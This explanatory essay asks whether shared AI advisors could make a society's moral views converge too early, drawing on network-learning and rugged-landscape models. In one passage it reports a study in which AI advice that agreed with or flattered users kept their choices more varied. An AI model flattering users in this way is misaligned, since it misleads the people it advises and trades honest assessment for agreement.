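# Shared AI advisors and the disagreement that collective moral inquiry needs

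## The question and the argument behind it

A shared AI advisor is one AI system, or several very similar ones, that a large part of a population consults. Conversational AI now has more than a billion monthly users. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, warn that if many people defer to the same few systems on similar personal questions, their decisions may become more alike. Models of group learning make this worry more precise. In some of them, a group whose members immediately share everything settles on a worse answer because nobody tried the better one for long enough. The question is whether AI advisors could have the same effect on a society's moral and political views. Tiribelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, describes AI's effect on collective moral progress as underexplored.

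People already bring moral questions to these systems, such as how far to go in prolonging a parent's life. In *What Using AI for My Mom’s Cancer Taught Me*, Bailey (2026) describes turning to AI after his mother's cancer returned and second opinions brought different treatments and philosophies of care. He compares the choice to a bet that the side effects will be worth it. In The India Forum's *Vigil with ChatGPT* (2026), a daughter recounts asking the chatbot at five in the morning when the agony would end, while her 94-year-old mother gasped for breath on the floor below. Thirty years ago, each would have asked a different doctor, priest or sister. Suppose instead that a hundred thousand families in their position ask the same three or four systems. If the systems lean toward one answer and the families follow it, few will try anything else, and society will learn little about how the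 alternatives turn out.

How common such requests are depends on what one counts. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic researchers sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot and classed about 6 percent as requests for personal guidance. Ethics was a small category among the nine topics, while health, careers, relationships and money made up 76 percent. But the question about the dying parent would probably be classed under health, so the label understates the moral content. Only 22 percent of the people asking for guidance mentioned another source of support, though others may have had one without mentioning it. In a British poll from October 2026, reported in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found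 it more helpful than friends or family. Some people also see AI answers without seeking advice. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and 60 percent read the AI summaries in search results.

People also tend to ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues sorted tens of thousands of real prompts by whether the user wanted a verdict or help in reaching one. For example, a user could ask whether a manager's criticism was unfair, or ask what to consider in deciding whether it was. Among prompts about what to believe, including moral judgments, more than 90 percent asked for a verdict. The researchers did not measure whether people then followed the chatbot's advice.

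### The basic terms

Collective moral inquiry is how a society examines, tries out and revises its moral and political views. Much of this happens through discussion, but people also learn from seeing different views put into practice. For example, when a relative is dying, some families continue every treatment to the end and others choose hospice care. Hospitals also write different rules. Nurses and relatives see the results and tell other people. John Stuart Mill called trials of this kind "experiments in living".

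Transient diversity is a variety of views or practices that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. The term comes from the philosophy of science. In *Theory-Choice, Transient Diversity and the Efficiency of Scientific Inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019) describe it as parallel exploration of rival theories that continues until the community can identify the best one and converge on it.

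Premature convergence happens when people agree before the better alternatives have had a fair test. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) illustrates it with the history of peptic ulcers. Doctors long disputed whether stomach acid or bacteria caused ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule bacteria out, and research on that hypothesis nearly stopped for about two decades. In 1979 Robin Warren observed bacteria in a human stomach, and the work he and Barry Marshall published in the 1980s eventually convinced other scientists that bacteria were the main cause. The doctors who dropped the bacterial hypothesis need not have been careless, since they were following the best evidence then in print.

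Network density is the share of possible links between members of a group that actually exist. A group of ten people has 45 possible links. If they sit in a ring and each talks only to the two people beside them, 10 of those links exist and the density is about 22 percent. If everyone talks to everyone, the density is 100 percent.

### What "hyperconnectivity" can mean

Hyperconnectivity is a state in which nearly everyone's views are quickly available to nearly everyone else, directly or through a common intermediary. Writers use this and similar terms for quite different arrangements.

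The simplest case is an increase in the number of links between people, or network density. Telephones, group chats and social media all increase it, with or without AI. This is a concern because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains, if a misleading idea spreads through a community too quickly, its members may lock in on it and stop looking for a better one.

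A single source that everyone consults is a different arrangement, and it adds little to a network's density. If a million people never speak to one another but all consult one advisor, the network, counting the advisor as a member, has a million links out of roughly 500 billion possible ones, a density of about two in a million. Yet any two people are only two steps apart. *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (Angere and Olsson, 2017) summarizes a similar model by the economists Bala and Goyal. In that model, inquirers standing in a line, who see only their neighbours' results, all learn which of two methods is better. If the line also has a small "royal family" that communicates with everybody, the population sometimes ends up with the worse method.

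Unlike other royals, though, an AI advisor runs no trials of its own. Angere and Olsson suggest that a go-between that selects what to transmit, such as a scientific journal, may be best modelled as a member of the network that does no inquiry. That fits a chatbot fairly well, but a journal carries new results from some researchers to others, whereas what a family learns from its own decision reaches a chatbot late or never, through the text on which developers train later models. A shared advisor can therefore spread one opinion widely without pooling the experience of the people it advises.

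Many sources can also give the same answer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compares groups of people with groups of AI models on standardized survey questions. Before discussion, the average distance between two members was about 18.8 in the human groups and about 6.5 in the AI groups. Mixing models from different families raised the AI figure only to about 9.5. In a smaller medical study, described in the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test*, a medical student, a physician and an ethicist asked five 2024-era chatbots about withdrawing care from a dying patient who could not decide and had named no one to do so. All five agreed that nobody should rely on AI alone, and their suggestions included deferring to an ethics committee or the physicians. The ethicist held that only a surrogate, usually a relative, may make that decision. One scenario and one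 ethicist cannot show which side was right, but someone who consulted all five chatbots would not have heard the ethicist's view.

Sources that give the same answer can mislead people by appearing to be independent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with panels of AI advisors, found that pressure to conform improved people's decisions when the advice was accurate, and that a single dissenting advisor weakened this pressure. Its discussion warns that people can mistake fluent, unanimous advice for reliable advice.

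The distinction affects which remedies would work. Slowing communication between people would not reduce the influence of a common advisor. Breaking up a dominant AI company would end reliance on one source, but if the successors trained their models on similar data in similar ways, the public would still hear the same opinion from all of them.

### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about shared advisors runs as follows.

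1. Dense sharing can end a group's exploration too early.
2. A shared advisor acts on a population like dense sharing.
3. Moral inquiry resembles the search that the models describe.
4. So shared advisors may damage collective moral inquiry.

Mathematics, computer simulations and laboratory experiments on human groups all bear on the claim about dense sharing. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found that a simulated community can, but need not, be more reliable when its members know less of one another's results. Such a community also takes longer to agree. Angere and Olsson reproduced the harm from dense sharing in their own simulation, but found that denser groups could do better if members passed on only what they judged highly certain and did not repeat old information without new evidence. AI advice seems likely to cause such repetition,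 because a chatbot may give the same argument to a million people, and when two of them discuss it, each may take the other's agreement as new evidence.

To test whether a shared advisor acts like dense sharing, researchers can add an AI to the network models, measure how alike AI answers are, and run experiments on how advice affects people. Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), AI advice made participants' choices converge. They converged more in conversations where the AI raised more objective facts, and less where it agreed with the user or flattered them. This convergence may be healthy, since people who learn the same relevant fact should move closer together. Flattery, though a fault in other respects, preserves variety by repeating people's own opinions back to them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar tension, in which accuracy-driven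 defaults pull everyone toward mainstream views while personalization pushes users into separate bubbles. People who share an advisor can therefore still receive different answers.

Not everyone defers to AI, either. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, one participant said that the AI "led me to think as if it were murder." Another thought AI was too undeveloped to trust on such questions. A third recalled wavering, then rereading the question and concluding that the original answer was more moral.

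Whether moral inquiry resembles the search in the models is mostly a philosophical question. Many of the models are bandit models, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In them, agents learn how good an option is only when someone chooses it. Bailey's bet has part of that structure, since a family that chooses one treatment never sees how the other would have gone. But families can disagree about whether three more weeks in hospital were a win, whereas everyone counts a slot machine's coins the same way. Singer and Garzino Demo, who write about scientific discovery, argue that the benefits of diverse groups come from the mathematical structure of difficult problems, not from specifically human features. If that is right, the results should apply to any subject with the same structure, and the dispute is over whether morality has it. Someone who thinks that no moral view is better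 than another will deny that a society can converge on the wrong one, while someone who thinks that careful argument settles moral questions without any trial will want arguments to spread as fast as possible.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 51 percent. Direct evidence is hard to imagine, because nobody can run the same society twice, once with shared advisors and once without.

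### Disagreement that ends and disagreement that does not

The four-step argument values disagreement as a means. Many people also value it for its own sake, because they think a world with many ways of life is richer than a world with one. They would regret a loss of variety even if everyone had converged on the truth. That position is respectable, but it is separate and supports different policies. Someone who wants transient diversity will be glad to see a disagreement end once the alternatives have had a fair test. Few people would want to revive the nineteenth century's disagreement over slavery for the sake of variety.

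Polarization differs from both. A polarized society has opposing camps whose members discount evidence from the other side, so they keep disagreeing whatever anyone finds out. There may be very little variety, if the members of each camp think alike. Polarization can't be distinguished from transient diversity with a single opinion poll, because a population split evenly over assisted dying looks the same in either case. Researchers have to track whether people change their minds over time when they learn something. This makes AI advisors harder to judge, since a system that draws everyone toward the middle may calm a polarized public and also end a disagreement from which people were still learning. *Beyond Accuracy* makes the related point that convergence may look desirable in a polarized world and still stifle dissent and discourage exploration.

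Never reaching agreement also does harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that where information flows slowly and sparsely, an insight that could lead to the best solution may stay hidden from most of the community for a long time. Meanwhile, people live and die under the worse practice. Lasting doubt can also be exploited, as when tobacco companies funded research into other causes of lung disease to keep the question of smoking unsettled.

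Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 patients a year die under one of two practices, and that everyone agrees on what a good death is. The better practice gives 60 percent of patients a good death and the worse one 50 percent. If every hospital settles at once on the worse practice, 10 patients a year lose out, or 200 over twenty years. If the hospitals stay evenly divided for all twenty years, 100 lose out. If they stay divided for four years, compare results and all adopt the better practice, 20 do. Nobody loses out if they all settle at once on the better practice, so the four-year trial is worthwhile only if the chance of settling on the worse one is above one in ten. An advisor with a better record than that would justify skipping the trial, but people can only establish such a record on questions where somebody has tried both options.

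## Models in which sharing evidence makes a group drop the better option

An option that nobody tries produces no evidence. Bandit models formalize this problem. In some of them, people who share all their evidence and reason correctly from it still permanently abandon the better of two options.

### The model of Bala and Goyal

The economists Bala and Goyal (1998) asked when people who learn from their neighbours end up making the best choice. One comparison they used was African farmers deciding whether to plant a new seed. A farmer knows what the old crop yields. The new seed may yield more or less, and she can find out only by planting it or watching someone who does.

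In the model, the world is in one of two states. In one state the new option pays better on average than the old one, and in the other state it pays worse. The old option pays the same in both, so using it reveals nothing about the new one. Each person, or agent, starts with a belief between 0 and 1 that the new option is better. Every round has the same steps:

1. Each agent takes the option that looks better to her. If the possible gain and the possible loss from switching are equal, she takes the new option when her belief is above one half.
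2. She receives a payoff that depends partly on luck.
3. She sees her own payoff and the payoffs of her neighbours, meaning the agents with whom she has a link.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule and goes on to the next round.

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the old option succeeds half the time, while the new one succeeds with probability 0.5 + f in the good state and 0.5 − f in the bad state. When an agent has seen s successes and u failures of the new option, her odds that it is better change as follows:

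new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + f) / (0.5 − f))^(s − u)

A success and a failure cancel out, and only the surplus of one over the other counts.

These agents are shortsighted because they never choose an option just to learn about it. They are also a little naive, because they learn from a neighbour's results but infer nothing from her choice of option, which might be evidence of what her other neighbours had found.

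Bala and Goyal proved that if news can travel between any two agents through some chain of neighbours, all agents get the same payoff in the long run. When the options differ in value, the agents therefore all end up choosing the same one, though not necessarily the better one. Once everyone has gone back to the old option, they get no more evidence about the new one and have no reason to try it again.

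### Four researchers and two unlucky results

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how this can happen with an example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one that they understand well. Researchers A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively. Only C and D think it more likely than not, so only they try it. The new treatment is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each result a researcher learns of multiplies their odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

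| Researcher | Starting belief | Belief if she sees only her own result | Belief after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 (no trial of her own) | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 (no trial of her own) | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

When the four meet and share their results, every belief falls below one half, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If D had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another trial. The researchers make no mistake, since each is right to count both experiments. Their bad luck is not extraordinary either, since two unfavourable results in a row have a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

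Suppose that later trials follow the same probabilities, with a 0.6 chance of a favourable result. D gives up once unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones by two, and C gives up once the gap is one. By the standard gambler's ruin formula, the chance of ever giving up is (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9, for D and 2/3 for C. If the four share everything, D is the last to give up, so the group drops the better treatment once unfavourable results lead by two in the pooled evidence. The chance of that is again 4/9, or about 44 percent. If C and D work apart, the group loses the treatment only if both give up, because anyone who never gives up will eventually gather enough evidence to persuade the others when they share results. The chance that both give up is 4/9 × 2/3, or about 30 percent.

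### The royal family

In Bala and Goyal's model of neighbours on a line, the agents always find the better option, under mild assumptions about starting beliefs, because the line is infinitely long. Some agents will have bad luck and give up on that option, but the chance that everyone does is zero. Somewhere a stretch of agents gets good results, and those results spread outward from neighbour to neighbour.

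Adding a royal family, whom everybody can see, removes this protection. If the royals have a run of bad results with the new option, everyone in the line sees it at once, and the whole population may go back to the old option, even though each agent has more data than they would without the royals. Bala and Goyal found that learning goes much better in societies with "local independence", where some agents have no neighbours in common, so their runs of bad results stay separate. The working-paper version, *Learning from Neighbors*, adds that diversity seems less likely to last as a society becomes more integrated.

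Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) showed that a population can fail to learn which option is better even when its agents are clever enough to choose strategically. Their example has a royal clique whose members all observe one another, and the failure occurs in some of the example's equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone.

### More links, faster agreement, more mistakes

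A royal family adds links and also puts a few agents at the centre. Zollman simulated small groups in three arrangements to find out which of these changes causes the harm, and whether the result holds in groups of ordinary size. In a cycle, the agents stand in a ring and each sees only her two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one agent is also linked to all the others, like a royal family of one. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone.

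He made the new option the better one, gave the agents random starting beliefs and ran each simulation 10,000 times. A run ended when all the agents had gone back to the old option, or when all were more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one was better. At every group size, the cycle succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network has no centre, so having a centre can't be the cause of the lower success rates.

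Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among the networks of six, density predicted failure better than any other common measure. Clustering, the extent to which an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, also made failure somewhat more likely. Inequality in the number of links did not correlate with success.

When the new option gave disappointing results, about four times as many agents stopped using it in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent was still using it, she was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round if she was in the complete network. In the sparse network, a run of unlucky results affected only one neighbourhood, and agents elsewhere kept using the new option.

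Sparse networks also spread favourable evidence slowly, so their members take longer to settle on the better option. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing almost any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest linked every member to every other, or nearly did. Success rates for the six-member networks all lay between about 80 and 90 percent, but the slowest took several times as long on average as the fastest. Zollman warns against taking the success rates literally, because they depend on the payoffs he chose. He leaves open whether speed or reliability matters more, since that depends on the situation.

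Sparse communication protects a group from dropping the better option only when that option is the new one. When the old option is better, every network eventually settles on it and extra links only speed this up, so sparse communication offers no such protection to a group whose existing practice is already best.

### Ulcers and stubbornness

In a second model, from 2010, Zollman looked for other ways to keep a group from giving up on the better option too soon. His example was ulcer research, where the 1954 study misled researchers. Palmer, a gastroenterologist, had examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he used a stain that does not show the ulcer bacterium well. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities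 eventually fined him. Even after Warren and Marshall found the bacterium, Marshall had such trouble convincing colleagues that he drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Zollman suggests that things might have gone better if fewer researchers had heard of Palmer's result, or if more had been too stubborn to believe it.

In the 2010 model, neither option is fully known. Each agent starts with something like an imaginary record of past trials for each option, and the longer the record, the less new evidence changes her estimate. For example, two agents might both expect an option to succeed half the time, one with a record of 4 successes and 4 failures and the other with 50 of each. If both then see 8 successes in 12 trials, the first agent's estimate rises to 0.60 and the second agent's only to 0.52.

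The cycle again did best and the complete network worst when agents had short imaginary records, but the order reversed when the records could run to several thousand trials. Agents with such long records were stubborn. They did not drop an option after a little bad luck, so they could safely share all their evidence, and they needed all of it to change their minds. Limiting information helped, and so did stubbornness, but combining them did harm. Many groups that were both stubborn and sparsely connected still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, when Zollman stopped the simulation and counted them as failures. He concluded that diversity is valuable only while it is transient.

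Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, points out that the agents in all these networks would have found the better option given enough time, so the stubborn and isolated groups were only extremely slow to find it.

### How narrow the effect is

Zollman's results depend on a very hard problem, in which the old option succeeds 50 percent of the time and the better one 50.1 percent. An agent who tries the better option 1,000 times in a round will see fewer than 500 successes in about 46 percent of rounds, so she learns very little from a single round about which option is better.

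*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) reports simulations of the same model with easier problems, larger groups and different amounts of data. It compares the cycle with the complete network, using at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. In groups of ten, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. At that success rate, only about 5 percent of rounds mislead an agent, so a sparse network has few misleading results to keep from spreading.

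Larger groups also did well without any limit on sharing. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as long. Smaller batches of data increased the cycle's advantage, because small samples mislead more often. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the cycle, but for most settings they detected no difference.

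Zollman's result would lead to odd practical advice in any case, because a group would have to share less data exactly when good data are scarce. In the abstract of a preprint of the article, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (2016), the same researchers called reduced connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version is milder and suggests better remedies. People can share everything and still avoid a hasty mistake if some of them keep investigating the less promising option, or if the whole group insists on more data before dropping either one.

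A related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, which Rosenstock and colleagues also reran, supports the idea of continued investigation. Its agents sometimes try the option that looks worse. The cycle earned more than the complete network when agents did this 5 percent of the time, but less when they did it 35 percent of the time. These differences also shrank as the problem became easier.

In these simulations, the agents' starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them try the new option in the first round. New practices in real life usually start with far fewer people, so the results for large groups don't settle what would happen in a society of millions. If only five families in a large city choose an unusual kind of care for a dying parent, their neighbours have five results to learn from, however many neighbours there are.

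### Changing the assumptions

Rosenstock and colleagues changed the model's numbers but kept its structure. Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed the structure in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* and concluded that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context. In their version, work on the better theory becomes more successful over time and work on the worse theory less so, as happened with antibiotics and antacids. Every group then finds the better theory eventually, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long each group took.

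Frey and Šešelja also made the agents more cautious. In one version, a researcher switches theories only after the rival has looked better for ten rounds. This is reasonable, since early evidence is often poor and changing direction takes time and equipment. In another version, she treats the two theories as equally good unless her estimates of their success rates differ by at least 0.1. With either kind of caution, the cycle lost its advantage over the complete network and sometimes did worse. They also let researchers improve their work in response to criticism from the rival side, but according to Šešelja, criticism alone was not enough for the complete network to catch up.

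In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja then returned to the ulcer case and looked for simulated histories that resembled the real one. Ulcer researchers worked on both theories for at least half a century, agreed on the wrong one for about thirty years and accepted the right one in the 1990s. The wrong consensus lasted for less than a third of the whole period. Of about 310,000 runs for each network, 21,705 fitted this pattern on the cycle and 1,802 on the complete network. Fully connected groups usually agreed much too early to resemble the ulcer researchers. Frey and Šešelja therefore doubt that wide sharing caused the mistake, and think a lack of caution or of mutual criticism is a more likely cause.

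That conclusion weakens but does not refute Zollman's best-known illustration. Frey and Šešelja call their analysis a first step, and they compared only the two extremes, a ring and a complete network. They also kept each network fixed throughout a run, whereas ulcer researchers may have worked in loose contact for decades and then all read the same prominent study. In that case, the field became more connected at the wrong time.

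### Sharing opinions as well as evidence

The agents in Zollman's models share their results but not their opinions, so two agents who have seen the same evidence can still disagree because they started from different beliefs. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues studied what happens when agents share opinions too. They simulated fully connected groups of 3 to 12 agents, who first pooled their results and then learned each other's estimates of the two options. Some groups were steadfast and ignored these estimates. In others, the agents conciliated, which means they adjusted their beliefs in response to disagreement, for example by adopting the average of everyone's estimates or by keeping their own estimate but holding it less firmly.

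When agents always chose the option that looked best, conciliation made the groups clearly less likely to find the better option. Agents who average their estimates after every round all hold the same opinion, so they all try the same option, and one misleading batch of evidence can lead the whole group to switch to the worse one. Agents who only become less confident have much the same problem, because new evidence quickly moves all their opinions in the same direction.

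The harm disappeared when agents tried the apparently worse option 0.5 percent of the time. Conciliators still agreed with one another, but they kept learning about both options and did as well as the steadfast groups. Making agents wait before switching helped less. Steadfast groups stayed ahead when the wait was ten rounds, and when it was fifty, steadfast groups of ten succeeded in 95.7 percent of runs, compared with 93.1 percent for conciliating groups of the same size.

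This model fits the worry about AI advice better than Zollman's, because a person who asks an AI for a verdict receives an opinion, often without the evidence behind it. It also shows that sharing opinions can do harm that sharing evidence alone does not. Even in a complete network, differences in starting beliefs keep some agents on the unpopular option for a while, and averaging opinions removes those differences.

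### What survives

According to Šešelja, heavy sharing of evidence can make a group abandon the better option only when the problem is difficult, the group has no other source of diversity, such as stubbornness, and work on one option reveals little or nothing about its rival. This last condition often fails in science, where a study that supports one theory may expose a flaw in another. When Borg and colleagues modeled scientists exchanging arguments of this kind, the best-connected groups did best, partly because isolated scientists missed objections to their own theories.

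The conditions are restrictive, but they describe a recognizable situation, in which two practices differ a little, luck plays a large part, few people are trying the newer practice and others learn about it only from them. The benefit of transient diversity is also much more robust than the benefit of sparse networks. Rosenstock and colleagues found that transient diversity helped in all the models they discussed. Zollman's recent survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that diversity helps with difficult problems in both bandit and rugged-landscape models, but brings little benefit when problems are easy. He gives no general answer to whether more connections are good or bad. He also warns that the social arrangements that preserve diversity slow agreement, and that some of them tend to produce polarization.

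The strongest objection to limiting communication is that a group would be better protected against dropping the better option if its members occasionally and deliberately tried the one that looked worse. Zollman notes that such exploration is a public good. The person who tries the less promising option risks a worse outcome while everyone else shares the benefit, so people left to themselves may do too little of it. A family deciding about a dying parent has almost no reason to choose the care it thinks worse so that strangers can learn from the outcome. When families disagree about which care is better, nobody needs to make that sacrifice, because some families will choose each option in the belief that it is better.

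## Models of search among many possible solutions

In a bandit model, the options are few and everyone knows what they are. Many practical problems instead involve a combination of decisions, and the best combination may be one that nobody has tried. Researchers model such problems as rugged landscapes, in which each point is a possible combination and its height shows how good that combination is. Someone who keeps making small improvements will climb the nearest hill, which may not be the highest.

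### A hospital with three decisions

The most common version is the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin developed in 1987 to study how genes interact. N is the number of yes-or-no decisions, and K is the number of other decisions that affect the value of each one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital must decide whether to send dying patients home, whether to keep a nurse on call at night and whether to train families in pain relief. Here N is 3. Let K be 1, so that the value of home care depends on the night nurse, the value of the nurse depends on the training, and the value of the training depends on whether patients are at home. Each decision, whether yes or no, contributes between 0 and 10 points, and the hospital's score is the average:

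score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Each contribution c depends on one decision and on the K others that affect it.

| Home care | Night nurse | Family training | Points from each decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| yes | no | no | 0, 6, 3 | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 6, 3, 6 | 5 |
| no | no | yes | 6, 3, 3 | 4 |
| yes | yes | no | 9, 3, 3 | 5 |
| yes | no | yes | 0, 3, 9 | 4 |
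| no | yes | yes | 6, 6, 3 | 5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 9, 6, 9 | 8 |

A hospital that says no to everything scores 6. If it only starts sending patients home, the points for home care fall from 6 to 0, because nobody answers the phone at night, and the points for leaving families untrained fall from 6 to 3, because those families now give the care. Making any one or two of the three changes lowers the score, but making all three raises it to 8. Saying no to everything is a local best, so a hospital that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave it. If hospitals always make the best single change available, half of the eight starting points lead to 6 and half to 8.

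In simulations, the computer draws the contributions at random. When K is 0, each decision can be settled separately and the landscape has a single hill. When K is N − 1, every change alters every contribution, so the scores of neighbouring combinations are unrelated. With 20 decisions, there are about a million combinations, each with 20 neighbours one change away. In that case, each combination has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all its neighbours, so there are about 50,000 local bests. Most studies use values of K in between, where similar combinations have somewhat similar scores.

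### Fast networks lead early and finish lower

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) placed networks of agents on NK landscapes. Each agent starts with a random combination of decisions. When she compares her combination with her neighbours', she copies the best of theirs if it scores higher than her own. Otherwise, she changes one decision at random and keeps the change if it improves her score.

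On rugged landscapes, agents in the complete network scored higher early on, but agents in a network where each saw only those close to them scored higher in the end. In a complete network, everyone sees the leading combination and copies it at once, which is reasonable because copying raises each agent's score. But this reduces a hundred starting points to one, and the whole group then climbs a single hill. In the local network, the same combination spreads to a few agents at a time. Agents far away keep climbing other hills, and one of them may overtake the early leader.

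The complete network does better on simple problems. With only one hill, every agent climbs towards the same top, and slow communication delays those who are behind. The complete network also does better when time is short, because the local network needs many rounds to catch up. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) found the same pattern when they varied how often agents copied instead of whom they could see. More frequent copying brought faster early gains but less exploration in the long run.

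### How people copy

Lazer and Friedman's result also depends on agents copying the best solution they can see. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) compared this rule with copying the most common solution. Each simulation ran for 200 rounds, with 100 agents in one of ten networks, and each solution consisted of 15 decisions. Agents looked at three or nine of their contacts. Under either rule, they switched only if the other solution scored higher than their own, and otherwise tried a change by themselves.

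When agents copied the best solution, networks that spread information slowly did better on rugged problems, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution. Barkoczi and Galesic measured a network's slowness by its diameter, the number of steps between its two most distant members. Across the ten networks, the correlation between diameter and final score was 0.83 when agents copied the best solution and −0.77 when they copied the most common one.

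Agents who looked at three contacts and copied the most common solution did best of all on rugged problems, and in every network they beat agents who copied the best solution they saw. Early in the search, three contacts usually have three different solutions, so the agent finds no majority and keeps searching by herself. A solution starts to spread only after several agents have adopted it. Because this rule delays agreement, the network can spread solutions quickly without the group settling too early. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of network research, concludes that groups generally do best when either the network or the copying rule favours exploration and the other favours exploitation. If that holds for shared advisors, which put everyone within two steps of everyone else, the danger of settling too early is greatest when people adopt whatever the advisor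 ranks first.

Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, compared two communities of 100 agents with the same landscape, network and starting solutions. In the first, agents copied their best-performing neighbour. In the second, they copied a random neighbour who was doing better than they were. The first community led early, but the second usually finished higher because its members spread out over several decent solutions and explored the area around each. Adding links clearly lowered the first community's final score but hardly affected the second's.

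An agent gives up less by following Wu's rule than by deliberately trying an option that looks worse, which is the remedy in bandit models. She never moves to a solution worse than her own, and loses only the difference between a better solution and the best one in view. Agents are still tempted to free-ride, because in a mixed community those who copied the best solution scored higher in the early rounds and ended up with the same solution as everyone else.

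The advantage is less reliable when agents copy in every round, because varied solutions help only if agents have time to develop them. Suppose some agents hold a good solution near a high peak, and others hold a slightly worse one near a lower but still fairly high peak. If the agents with the worse solution reach their peak first, everyone may move there before anyone finds the higher one.

Drawing on a shared source of solutions can reduce diversity less than copying a leader does. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) models 100 firms that face 48 decisions and look to others only when no single change of their own helps. The model's measure of diversity fell by 0.140 when firms copied the best peer they could see, but by only 0.060 when they chose from a shared catalogue of practices common among leading firms, after checking which practice suited them. The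 two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the checking. In a separate test, though, performance fell when every firm had to adopt the most widely supported practice.

Almirall and Tucci also redrew the landscape halfway through some runs to simulate a complete change in circumstances. What firms had learned about the practices in the catalogue no longer applied, yet fewer than one in twelve of those practices lost support, so a practice's popularity was poor evidence that it still worked.

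### Transient diversity as a general principle

Slow networks, small samples and Wu's rule all keep a group's solutions varied for longer. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why all three methods work. They hold that anything that prolongs this transient diversity improves the solution the group finally agrees on, but also lengthens the search. They compare this to research on the evolution of altruism, for which biologists proposed kinship, reciprocity and several other explanations, and later came to see them all as ways for cooperators to deal mostly with one another.

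Smaldino and colleagues describe eight mechanisms and do not claim that the list is complete.

| Mechanism | How it keeps solutions varied |
|---|---|
| Different starting beliefs | People begin their search in different places |
| Different ways of searching | Some people make small changes while others take risks |
| Sparse networks | Distant members do not hear of one another's solutions for some time |
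| Slow or occasional contact | People search more on their own between exchanges |
| Errors in communication | Copies differ from the original |
| Inertia | People switch only to a solution that is much better than their own |
| Selective learning | People learn only from certain others, or wait until several agree |
| Mild distrust of outsiders | Each group keeps its own views for longer |

The evidence comes from six kinds of model, including bandits, NK landscapes and models of evolution. One of them, James March's 1991 model of an organization, resembles the case of a shared advisor. Members learn from the organization's official beliefs, which in turn shift towards what members agree on. The organization ended up with more accurate beliefs when its members adopted the official ones slowly, because fast learners gave up their own views before the organization could learn from them. In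 *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025), which models groups foraging together, the search was most efficient when the group began as several separate clusters that merged as information built up.

Agreement among six kinds of model is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they share their main assumptions. Smaldino and colleagues list four: the problem is well specified, it is too hard for one person to solve, everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and everyone wants the group to succeed. The principle fails when these assumptions don't hold. Groups solve simple problems better when they communicate quickly, and people with conflicting interests may never agree.

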